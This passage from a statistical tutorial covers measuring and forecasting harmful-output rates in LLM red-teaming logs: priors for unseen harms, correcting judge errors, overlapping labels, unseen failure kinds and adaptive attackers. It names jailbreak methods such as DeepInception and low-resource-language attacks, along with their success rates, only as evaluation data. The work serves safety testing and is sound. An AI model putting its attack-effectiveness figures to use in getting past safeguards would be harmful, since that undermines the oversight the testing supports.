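The factor $(m+A')/(1+A')$ is 1 for a single attempt, about 1.5 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It reaches 2 when the forecast covers about as many attempts as the log. In 1,000 attempts we should expect 62 cases of fraud with a standard deviation of 18, compared with less than 8 if θ were fixed. The standard deviation of fraud's share of attempts falls from 2.9 percentage points over 100 attempts to 1.8 over 1,000. However many attempts the forecast covers, it can't fall below 1.7, which is the posterior uncertainty about θ. The team can lower that limit only by logging more attempts before making the forecast.

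### A harm that has never occurred

The log contains no self-harm output. To find the chance that the next 100 attempts contain one, first calculate the chance that they don't. By the one-step rule, the next attempt avoids self-harm with probability 202.5/203, the one after with probability 203.5/204, and so on:

$$P(\text{none in } m) = \prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{A' - \alpha_k + j}{A' + j} = \frac{\Gamma(A'-\alpha_k+m)\,\Gamma(A')}{\Gamma(A'-\alpha_k)\,\Gamma(A'+m)}.$$

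Here $\alpha_k$ is the prior's pseudo-count for self-harm, because the log contains no self-harm cases. For $m = 100$, the product is 0.818, so the chance of at least one case is 18%. With one pseudo-count per outcome, $A'$ is 206 and the product telescopes to 205/305, so the chance is 33%. With a pseudo-count of 1/6 per outcome, the chance is 6.5%.

| Pseudo-counts per outcome | At least one in 100 | At least one in 1,000 |
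|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 1/2 | 18% | 59% |
| 1/6 | 6.5% | 26% |

Every row uses the same log, but the answer for 100 attempts differs by a factor of five because it depends largely on the prior. With two pseudo-counts, Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range from 0 to 55%.

One might hope that a longer log would settle the matter, but it does so only in part. For a large $A'$, the chance of no case is close to

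$$\left(\frac{A'}{A'+m}\right)^{\alpha_k},$$

which depends on the length of the forecast relative to the log. After any long run of attempts without a case, the chance that an equally long run will contain one is about 50%, 29% or 11% under the three priors. More clean attempts do lower the chance for a fixed number of future attempts. But red teams usually want to predict what will happen when many more people use the model, and there the disagreement between the priors remains.

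Feng and colleagues derive the same ratio of gamma functions for an attacker who repeats attempts at one request. They use a Beta distribution to describe how success probabilities differ between requests, and estimate its parameters from results on many requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Their forecast works because they estimate the exponent α from data, but for a harm with no cases, the exponent depends entirely on the analyst's choice.

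One way to add information to the forecast is to use an informative prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this when the observed count is zero, because the standard noninformative priors can give conflicting results. Suppose logs of similar models contain one self-harm output in 500 attempts, and the team uses those counts at full weight as its whole prior. Then $\alpha_k = 1$, $A' = 700$, and the chance of a case in the next 100 attempts is 1 − 699/799, or 12.5%. That number is still a judgement, but other people can inspect the 500 attempts and debate whether the models were similar enough.

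The second is to estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. Queries with a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing harm will usually both appear as zeros in an ordinary log, although the latter is far more worrying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast rare behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude more queries.

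### The rule of three

Medicine has long had a quick rule for zero cases. If $n$ attempts produce no cases and $n$ is above 30, the upper 95% limit on the risk is $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember this rule when they read of a complication rate of zero. Cook (2010) explains the derivation in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. The limit is the rate $p$ at which the probability of seeing no cases in $n$ attempts would be only 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, since the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$.

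For self-harm in the log, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%. The uniform prior gives practically the same one-sided limit, while half a pseudo-count per outcome gives 0.9%. The 1.8% given earlier for the uniform prior was the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% of the probability above it. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) show in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule. Using the rule in a Bayesian analysis therefore amounts to choosing a prior that agrees with it.

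The 1.5% upper limit applies to the rate of self-harm outputs, but people misuse it to forecast counts. Tuyl and colleagues criticise the claim that 3 is a reasonable upper limit for the number of cases in a second experiment of the same size. If the rate were 1.5%, another 200 attempts would contain three self-harm outputs on average, and more than three about 35% of the time. The limit on the count should come from the posterior predictive distribution. Under the uniform prior, the probability of more than three cases is 5.9% and the probability of more than four is 2.9%, so the 95% limit is 4. The error is small here only because low rates in the posterior happen to offset most of the extra variation in the count.

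A worse mistake is to use the limit as the estimate in a further calculation. At a rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one self-harm output in 100 attempts is 78%, more than twice the figure under the most pessimistic of the three priors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can backfire, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such probabilities. For example, if ten harm categories each have zero cases in a log of 200 attempts, adding their ten limits gives a total harm rate of 15%. But the ten categories together also have zero cases, so applying the rule to the total gives 1.5%.

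### What has to stay the same

All these forecasts assume that the next attempts come from the same process as the logged ones, with the same or similar attackers, the same target model, the same protocol and the same labelling. A new release of the target can change every success rate. If attackers get four turns per attempt instead of one, an "attempt" becomes a different event, and a stricter judge can lower the harm counts even if the model is unchanged. The extra variance in the Dirichlet-multinomial accounts for uncertainty about a fixed θ, but not for these changes in θ. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their forecasts may change if the mixture of requests does.

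A change in the mix of attempts can make a forecast badly wrong even when the target behaves exactly as before. This could happen if the organisers ask for 70 of the next 100 attempts to aim at fraud, even if the five success rates in the log are exactly right.

| Harm category | Forecast from the log | Next attempts aimed at it | Success rate s | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 9.1 | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
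| Fraud | 6.2 | 70 | 0.24 | 16.8 |
| Privacy | 4.2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Violence | 1.2 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20.9 | 100 | | 22.1 |

The forecast for fraud was 6.2 with a standard deviation of 2.9, and the forecast probability of a count of 17 or more was about 0.2%. Under the new mix, such a count is ordinary. Checking the total would not reveal the change of mix, because the fall in the other categories nearly cancels the rise in fraud, and the resulting total of 22.1 is well within the forecast range for total harm.

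We can fix this by forecasting from $s$ and the new mix. The log has 12 successes in 50 attempts at fraud, so with half a pseudo-count each for success and failure, the posterior for the success rate is Beta(12.5, 38.5). The two-outcome version of the predictive formula then gives 17.2 expected cases in 70 attempts, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The range is much wider than before, partly because this forecast uses only the 50 attempts at fraud rather than all 200.

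The effect is just as large for self-harm, the harm with no cases. If the team aimed all of the next 100 attempts at self-harm, the chance of at least one success would be 59%, compared with 18% at the old mix. Only a tenth of the logged attempts aimed at self-harm, so 100 targeted attempts test the model on it about as much as 1,000 attempts at the old mix.

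## Labels that are wrong, overlap or are missing from the list

Every estimate so far treats the labels in the log as correct. A *judge*, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, assigns these labels, and judges make mistakes. The list of labels can also be flawed, because some outputs fit two categories and others fit none.

### Wrong labels

Let $E_{ab}$ be the probability that the judge gives label $a$ to an attempt whose true outcome is $b$. The log then shows label $a$ with probability

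$$\varphi_a = \sum_b E_{ab}\,\theta_b.$$

The Dirichlet-multinomial model estimates φ, the frequencies of the judge's labels, which generally differ from the true frequencies θ unless the judge is perfect. For a single harm, two numbers determine the table of error rates. The *sensitivity* $t$ is the share of true cases that the judge flags, and the *false-positive rate* $f$ is the share of all other outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs that the judge flags is then $\varphi = t\,\theta + f(1-\theta)$.

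Suppose the true rate of violent outputs is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of everything else. In 10,000 attempts, we expect the judge to flag 90 of the 100 violent outputs and 198 of the other 9,900. The log would then contain 288 outputs labeled violent, more than two thirds of them wrongly. The model's estimate of the rate would be 2.9%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 3.2%. Another 90,000 attempts would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 2.9%.

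If we know the error rates, we can solve for θ:

$$\theta = \frac{\varphi - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.01.$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges. In practice a team has to estimate $t$ and $f$ by checking some outputs by hand. If it checks $v_1$ outputs that contain the harm and $v_0$ that don't, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

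$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{v_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{v_1}\right].$$

Only the first term shrinks as the log grows. With $v_0 = 500$ and $v_1 = 100$, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for 200 attempts, 0.73 for 10,000 and 0.71 for an unlimited number. Even the smallest of these is large relative to an estimate of 1%. Hand-checking 5,000 non-violent outputs instead of 500 would reduce the standard error for 10,000 attempts to 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues give a procedure that uses a small pilot sample to decide how to split the hand-checking between the two groups.

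The correction can also give a negative rate. The 200-attempt log has two cases of violence, or 1%, which is less than this judge would flag if there were no violence, so the corrected rate is −1.1%. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) avoids this by giving θ, $t$ and $f$ prior distributions between 0 and 1 and updating all three together. It uses the example of a survey in which 50 of 3,330 Californians tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The survey's original estimate of the infection rate was 2.5% to 4.2%, after adjusting for differences between the sample and the population. But the test had also given 2 positives among 401 people known to be uninfected. Once Gelman and Carpenter allowed for the uncertainty in that error rate, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1.8%.

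The same approach works for the full table. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) uses one Dirichlet prior for the category shares and another for the judge's errors on each true category. With six outcomes, the table has 30 free entries. The entries for self-harm are the hardest to estimate, because a team that has never seen a self-harm output has no examples for checking the judge.

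A count of zero is weaker evidence of a low rate when cases can be missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that automated judges for transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the rule-of-three upper limit for self-harm rises from 1.5% to about 7.5%, because the zero count limits only the rate of detected cases.

### How much judges disagree

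In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight types of attack against three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. They scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences. The third used the language model Qwen3-30B to rate whether a response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

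| Success rate | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight attack types | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Unaltered requests, 100 responses each (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Of the eight attack types, "low-resource languages" ranked first by keywords (144 successes in 150 cases) and by the classifier (94), but last by Qwen3-30B (4). When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 had translated the request instead of answering it, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help. The classifier was not simply more lenient than Qwen3-30B, since it gave DeepInception no successes.

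Part of the disagreement may come from how each procedure chose among several responses to a request. The study has no independent reference labels, so it can't give error rates for any evaluator. An informal reading of the responses to unaltered requests put the success rate at about 42%, closest to Qwen3-30B's 50%. On one model, changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attack types, from 64% against 32% to 16% against 66%.

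More attempts also give a judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a 1% false-positive rate and 50 independent chances per request, an evaluator would report success on 39.5% of requests even if every response were harmless. In the invented log, where sessions have ten attempts, a 2% rate would make 18% of entirely harmless sessions look like successes.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then applied eight evaluators to identical outputs from Llama 2 and Llama 3. One researcher labelled 1,040 of these outputs by hand as a reference and found 48 successful attacks. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 outputs, but 39 of the 48 successful attacks were among the 112 on which they disagreed.

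| Evaluator | Successes missed (of 48) | False positives (of 992) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | | | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, has almost exactly the 2% false-positive rate of the example above, and 20 of its 65 flags are false. OpenAI Moderation's overall rate looks better only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. Of the 58 outputs it flagged, 13 were successes according to the hand labels. Those labels are one person's judgment, and some of these "errors" reflect a different idea of harm. Others are clear mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb.

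The error rates also changed with the target model. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3, mainly because it missed answers to requests for misinformation. If a team used the error rates from Llama 2 to correct the Llama 3 result, the reported rate of 1.9% would become 0.9%, even further from the 5.0% in the hand labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem on biology questions, where shared error rates made the better of two models appear worse with high confidence. The bias grows as $t - f$ shrinks, because the correction divides by this difference. A red team that compares target models therefore needs hand-checked outputs from each of them.

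Repeated judgments can help when hand labels are scarce. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proves that three yes/no judgments of each output are enough to identify the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates without reference labels, if the judgments are independent given the truth and the judge does better than chance. Three judgments from the same model are unlikely to be independent in this sense, since the model may well repeat its mistakes.

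### Overlapping labels

A fraudulent output may also expose someone's private data. Suppose the reviewers of the invented log had given each output every label that fits, and 5 of the 12 fraud outputs were also among the 8 privacy outputs. The log would still contain 40 harm tags, but on only 35 outputs. An analyst who counted each tag as a separate attempt would report a total harm rate of 20% instead of 17.5%.

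The multinomial model also gets the variation wrong. It gives the counts of two outcomes a covariance of $-n\,\theta_c\,\theta_d$, because an attempt that ends in one can't end in the other. If $\theta_{cd}$ is the probability that an output carries both tags, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x_c, x_d] = n\,(\theta_{cd} - \theta_c\,\theta_d).$$

The covariance between the fraud and privacy counts is +4.5, whereas the multinomial formula gives −0.5. The total number of fraud and privacy tags therefore has a standard deviation of 5.3, not the 4.2 that the formula implies. The problem is greater in a log like Anthropic's, where one transcript could receive up to six tags.

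The simplest remedy for overlapping labels is to choose one primary label for each output. The counts are then multinomial again, but their meaning depends on the rule for choosing. If fraud always takes precedence over privacy, the privacy count falls from 8 to 3, and a reader may conclude that the model rarely leaks private data.

Combined categories keep all the information. "Fraud only" has 7 cases, "privacy only" 3 and "both" 5, and the merging rule recovers the total for either harm. But five harms give 32 combinations, including none, and 20 harms give over a million. With so many categories, the prior matters a great deal. If each of the 32 combinations gets half a pseudo-count, privacy starts with 8 pseudo-counts out of 16, because half of the combinations include it. Its estimate becomes 16/216, or 7.4%, although privacy appears in only 4% of the log. A pseudo-count of 1/32 per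 combination gives a more sensible 4.2%.

The third option is a separate yes/no model for each harm, with its own Beta distribution. Privacy again gets 8.5/201, or 4.2%, whatever other tags an output has. Correcting for wrong labels is also easier, since each harm needs only its own $t$ and $f$. But these models contain no information about overlap, so it is better to estimate the chance of any harm with one more yes/no model, which gives 35.5/201, or 17.7%. Treating the harms as independent would give 19.7%. For most red-team reports, these yes/no models are the best choice, with combined categories for the few pairs of harms whose overlap matters in itself.

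### Harms missing from the list

An "Other" category makes any list complete, and the model estimates its total probability like that of any other category. But that total doesn't show how many different harms the category contains. Twelve outputs under "Other" could be twelve cases of one new harm, which the team could name and fix, or twelve different harms, which would suggest that many more remain undiscovered.

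The *Good-Turing estimate*, which dates from the 1940s, uses this difference. Suppose harms come in many specific kinds, and kind $y$ has probability $p_y$ per attempt. For the next attempt to produce a new kind, it must produce some $y$ that none of the $n$ earlier attempts produced. The expected probability of this, called the *missing mass*, is $\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n$. Now let $N_1$ be the number of kinds that occur exactly once in $n+1$ attempts. The single occurrence can fall in any of the $n+1$ places, so

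$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y\,(1-p_y)^n,$$

which is the same sum. *Forking* (2026) uses this identity to estimate how often a language model will meet a new continuation of a text. In practice, we divide the number of kinds seen once by the number of attempts in the log.

Suppose reviewers sort the 40 harmful outputs in the invented log more finely and find 15 kinds of harm, of which 6 occur once and 3 occur twice. The chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is then about 6/200, or 3%. *Chao's lower bound*, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes as a companion to Good-Turing, estimates the minimum number of kinds not yet seen. It equals the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 36/6, so at least about six kinds probably remain unseen.

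The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort. With the original five categories, none occurs exactly once, so the estimate is 0 even though self-harm has not appeared yet. Very fine sorting makes almost everything look new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate.

A log of 200 attempts is also short for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for independent samples that holds for any number of kinds. At 95% confidence, it limits the error to 36 percentage points for 200 attempts and 5 points for 10,000. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but 3% is still a rough figure.

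The *Dirichlet process* is the Bayesian counterpart. Take a Dirichlet prior with $K$ kinds and $A/K$ pseudo-counts for each, and let $K$ grow without limit while $A$ stays fixed. The pseudo-counts of any one kind vanish, but all the unseen kinds together keep $A$. By the one-step rule from the previous section,

$$P(\text{kind } i \text{ again}) = \frac{x_i}{n+A}, \qquad P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{A}{n+A}.$$

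It makes sense to apply this only to the harmful outputs, so $n$ is 40. With $A = 8$, we would expect about 15 kinds among them, as in the log. The next harmful output then has an 8/48, or 17%, chance of being a new kind. Multiplying by the 20.1% chance that an attempt produces any harm gives a 3.4% chance of a new kind per attempt, close to the Good-Turing figure.

The agreement depends on choosing $A$ to fit the log. For a fixed $A$, the chance of a new kind is the same whether the 40 outputs contain 2 kinds or 30, which seems wrong. The *two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet* model adds a number $d$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the numerator $A$ with $A + d\,k$, where $k$ is the number of kinds seen so far. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) shows that for large samples, this model's estimates match a smoothed version of Good-Turing.

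Teams often want to know when they can stop looking for new kinds of failure. An ordinary Good-Turing error bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so it becomes unreliable if a team keeps checking it until it looks good. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the missing mass that stays valid however often the tester checks it. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. With perfect labels, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new failure was below 10%. With an automated judge and occasional hand checks, it took 8,943 sessions but only 896 hand labels.

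The certificate covers the probability of a new failure, not its severity, so the 10% can still include a rare catastrophe. It also requires the test tasks to follow the distribution expected in deployment, or to differ from it by a known ratio. Testers can calculate that ratio if they draw tasks at random from a distribution they chose, but not if human attackers pick their own targets.

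## Independence, exchangeability and differences between attackers

Even with perfect labels, the estimates and forecasts above depend on how attempts relate to one another. The model assumes that they are independent once θ is known. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the outcomes of two attempts, then for any outcomes $i$ and $j$

$$P(X_1 = i,\, X_2 = j \mid \theta) = \theta_i\,\theta_j,$$

and longer sequences multiply in the same way.

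While θ is unknown, the attempts are dependent. In the forecast for two attempts, one case of fraud raised the predicted chance of another. If we score each attempt 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the correlation between two attempts is $1/(A+1)$. This is 0.25 under the prior of half a pseudo-count per outcome. After the 200 logged attempts it falls to 1/204, because one more result hardly changes what the analyst believes about θ.

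*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) explains that this dependence reflects the analyst's learning, not a physical influence of one attempt on another. An analyst who assumed that attempts were independent outright, rather than independent once θ is known, would make the same prediction for attempt 201 as for attempt 1.

An adaptive attacker creates causal dependence between attempts, because the result of one attempt changes what the attacker tries next. The model can still work with some dependence of this kind, depending on whether the order of the results matters.

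### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence of outcomes is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it is equally probable. For example, "hate, nothing, fraud" must have the same probability as "fraud, hate, nothing" and the other four orderings. An analyst who keeps only the counts implicitly assumes exchangeability.

Independent attempts with a fixed θ are exchangeable, since a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, and averaging over θ doesn't change that. Bruno de Finetti proved a converse for two outcomes in the 1930s, and Hewitt and Savage later proved the most general form, according to *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024). For $K$ categories, the theorem concerns a sequence that could continue forever and remain exchangeable. The share of each outcome then settles on a limit $\theta_i$, and the probability of any particular sequence with counts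 $x_1, \dots, x_K$ is

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{K} \theta_i^{x_i}\; d\mu(\theta),$$

where μ is the probability distribution of those limits. So an analyst who thinks the order irrelevant, however long the red teaming goes on, must reason as if there were a fixed θ with μ as its prior.

The theorem doesn't require μ to be a Dirichlet distribution. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) recounts a result from the 1920s that adds a further condition. The philosopher W. E. Johnson considered exchangeable sequences with at least three possible outcomes, in which every finite sequence has positive probability. He showed that if the chance of each outcome on the next attempt depends only on $n$ and on that outcome's own count, then either the attempts are independent or the prior is a Dirichlet. This condition is why a hateful output and a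 refusal lower the estimate for violence equally, as noted earlier. An analyst who dislikes that property can choose a different prior and still assume exchangeability.

The condition that the sequence could continue forever is necessary. If a bag holds one "hate" label and one "fraud" label and we draw both, the two possible orders are equally probable, so the sequence is exchangeable, but the labels never match. No fixed θ or average over θ can produce this, because with two outcomes, two independent draws from the same θ match with probability at least 1/2, and averaging over θ preserves that bound.

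A mixture over θ is a good approximation for very long finite exchangeable sequences. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1980 that if $b$ attempts with $K$ possible outcomes belong to an exchangeable sequence of length $N$, then some mixture over θ gives the probability of every event involving those attempts to within $2Kb/N$. For ten attempts and six outcomes, the bound is $120/N$. The error is therefore at most one percentage point if the sequence could run to 12,000 attempts, but if it must stop at 200, the bound is 60 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing.

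Shuffling a log doesn't justify using the model to forecast. A random shuffle makes any log exchangeable, whatever the attackers did, but it only draws without replacement from the 200 existing labels. A forecast needs the logged attempts to be exchangeable with future ones.

### Four attackers

Whether an attacker adapts and whether the model fits are separate questions, as four simple cases show.

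| Attacker | Adapts to results | Exchangeable | Does a fixed θ describe the attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores results | No | Yes | Yes, the same θ in every run |
| Repeats what worked (urn) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a different θ in each run |
| Changes category after a refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Covers five different topics | No | Yes, if the order is random | No |

The attacker who ignores results picks each category at random with fixed probabilities. If the target model doesn't change either, the attempts are independent given θ, and everything in the earlier sections applies.

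The urn attacker favors categories that have already produced harm. Imagine a bag with half a ball for each of the five harm categories. (The starting weights of a Pólya urn needn't be whole numbers, as *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) points out.) The attacker draws a ball to choose a category and puts it back, and after a harmful output adds one more ball of that category. Suppose that attempts succeed 20% of the time in every category. After $S$ harmful outputs, $x_c$ of them in category $c$, the attacker picks $c$ with probability

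$$\frac{x_c + 1/2}{S + 5/2}.$$

This is the one-step prediction rule again, except that it now describes what the attacker does. Among the first three harmful outputs, the order "hate, hate, fraud" has probability

$$\frac{0.5}{2.5}\times\frac{1.5}{3.5}\times\frac{0.5}{4.5} \approx 0.95\%,$$

and "fraud, hate, hate" has the same factors on top in a different order. Failures have an 80% chance whatever the category and leave the bag unchanged, so it doesn't matter where they fall. The whole sequence is therefore exchangeable. Given the total number of harmful outputs, their division among the five categories follows exactly the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution.

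Fortini and Petrone note that the two-color Pólya urn began as a model of contagion, while Bayesian statisticians use the same formula to describe learning. The urn attacker is a case of contagion, because earlier results change its later choices, but nobody could tell this from the log of one run. An attacker who drew fixed preferences from a Dirichlet distribution at the start and then ignored every result would produce each possible sequence with the same probability as the urn attacker.

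The difference matters once there is a second attacker. In a long run, hate's share of the harmful outputs converges to a limit that varies between runs with a Beta(0.5, 2) distribution. The limit is below 1% in about 15% of runs and above 50% in about 12%. In 58% of runs, one of the five categories ends up with more than half of all harmful outputs, although the target model is equally vulnerable in all five. Ten thousand harmful outputs from one run would give a very narrow posterior for hate's share that would be accurate for the rest of that run. But the next attacker starts again with half a ball per category, so hate's share may converge to a very different value.

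Real attackers that learn also diverge from one run to another. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model three times with different random seeds. The attacker succeeded in 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% of its attempts, with 36,864 attempts per run. The parallel is loose, because the defending model was learning too.

Small changes to the urn attacker can also make the order of results matter. With two categories, and success rates of 30% for hate and 10% for fraud, "hate, nothing" has a probability of 11.3% and "nothing, hate" 12.0%, because an early success draws the attacker towards the easier category and makes a later failure less likely. *Characterization of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (Sariev and Savov, 2023) proves that if an urn adds a different total amount for different colors, the draws can be exchangeable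 only if they are independent. So the model generally doesn't fit an attacker who is more encouraged by one kind of success than by another.

The attacker who changes category after each refusal violates exchangeability more visibly. Suppose this attacker uses only hate and fraud, with success rates of 30% and 24%, starts with either at random, stays with a category after a success and switches after a failure. Two hate successes and one failure can occur in three orders, which have the same counts but different probabilities. "Hate, hate, nothing" has a probability of 3.2% and "nothing, hate, hate" 3.4%, but "hate, nothing, hate" is impossible because the failure sends the attacker to fraud.

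The last attacker is told to cover five different topics in five attempts, much like the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 log. If the topics come in random order, the sequence is exchangeable, but a sixth attempt would have to repeat a topic. Under any fixed attempt mix, the chance that five attempts cover five different topics is at most $5!/5^5$, or 3.8%. Here it is 100%, and no prior over attempt mixes can produce that probability. If the workers start with the easy topics, the order carries information and exchangeability fails too.

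### Attackers who differ but don't adapt

Falling success over a session looks like a sign of adaptation. It can also arise when every attacker's chances stay fixed. Suppose half of all attackers succeed with probability 0.5 on each attempt and the other half with probability 0.05, and each stops at the first success. For 1,000 attackers, the expected numbers are:

| Attempt | Strong attackers still trying | Weak attackers still trying | Successes | Success rate |
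|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 275 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 250 | 475 | 149 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 451 | 85 | 14.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 315 | 16 | 5.1% |

The strong attackers succeed early and leave, so the later attempts come mostly from weak ones. A reader of this table might mistake this effect for the target learning to resist, or the attackers running out of ideas. The effect can also hide real improvement by the attackers. For the success rate to stay at 27.5% on the second attempt, every remaining attacker would have to become a third more likely to succeed than on the first.

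The pooled rate is misleading too. A strong attacker needs 2 attempts on average to succeed and a weak one needs 20, so a pair of them produces 2 successes in 22 attempts, or 9.1%. But an attacker picked at random from the pair has a 27.5% chance of succeeding on any given attempt. The pooled rate is lower because it averages over attempts, and weak attackers make 91% of them.

Averaging the attackers' individual success rates does not solve the problem. An attacker who succeeds on the first attempt and then stops has a rate of 100%, and one who needs two attempts has a rate of 50%. In this example, the average is 42.5%, which is much too high. Using only first attempts gives the right answer, because no attacker has dropped out yet.

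In real data, a wide spread in the number of attempts before a first success suggests that the chance of success varies. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Against a defense based on a text classifier, teams made an average of 88.9 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 89. The difference rules out a single constant rate, but it doesn't show how much the teams differed in skill, because the figures combine several levels of difficulty and the teams could learn as they went.

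Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) removed adaptation altogether in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had a language model generate 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, unchanged and without chat history. Success rates still varied widely between attacks, with a cluster near zero and others much higher. Trying each attack once would estimate the average rate correctly but would not show this variation.

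De Finetti used the term *partial exchangeability* for observations that are interchangeable within a group but not between groups. His example was two coins that look almost alike. We learn something about one coin by tossing the other, but less than by tossing the coin itself. Fortini and Petrone give the corresponding theorem. If each attacker's attempts could continue forever and are exchangeable only with that attacker's other attempts, then each attacker $j$ has a separate $\theta_j$, and a joint prior links these. Attempts are then independent given the attacker's own $\theta_j$, but not given the average θ. A later section covers models that include this variation between attackers.

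To use any of this, an analyst needs to know who made each attempt and the order in which the attempts were made. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems with how a success rate was constructed often cannot be fixed afterwards unless the log is very detailed.

### How many independent attempts is a log worth?

Attempts by the same attacker tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information about attackers in general than the same number of attempts by different people. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures this resemblance. Score each attempt 1 if it produces the harm in question and 0 if not. Then ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same session. When sessions differ only in their fixed success rates $p_j$, with mean $p$,

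$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}{p(1-p)}.$$

If the overall rate is 20%, a ρ of 0.1 could mean that half the sessions have a rate of about 7% and the other half about 33%. In the example with strong and weak attackers, ρ is 0.25.

Now take a session of $b$ attempts. The variance of its total is the sum of $b$ variances, each $p(1-p)$, and $b(b-1)$ covariances, each $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{total}) = b\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (b-1)\rho\bigr].$$

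The factor in brackets is how much larger the variance is than it would be for independent attempts. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would give the same precision. (With $\rho = 1/(A'+1)$ and $b = m$, this is also the factor that widened the forecasts earlier. There it came from uncertainty about one shared θ, here from real differences between sessions.)

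For the invented log, with 20 sessions of 10 attempts and a total harm rate of 20%, the results are:

| ρ | Variance factor | Effective sample size | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 138 | 3.4 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 3.9 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 5.4 points |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 8.9 points |

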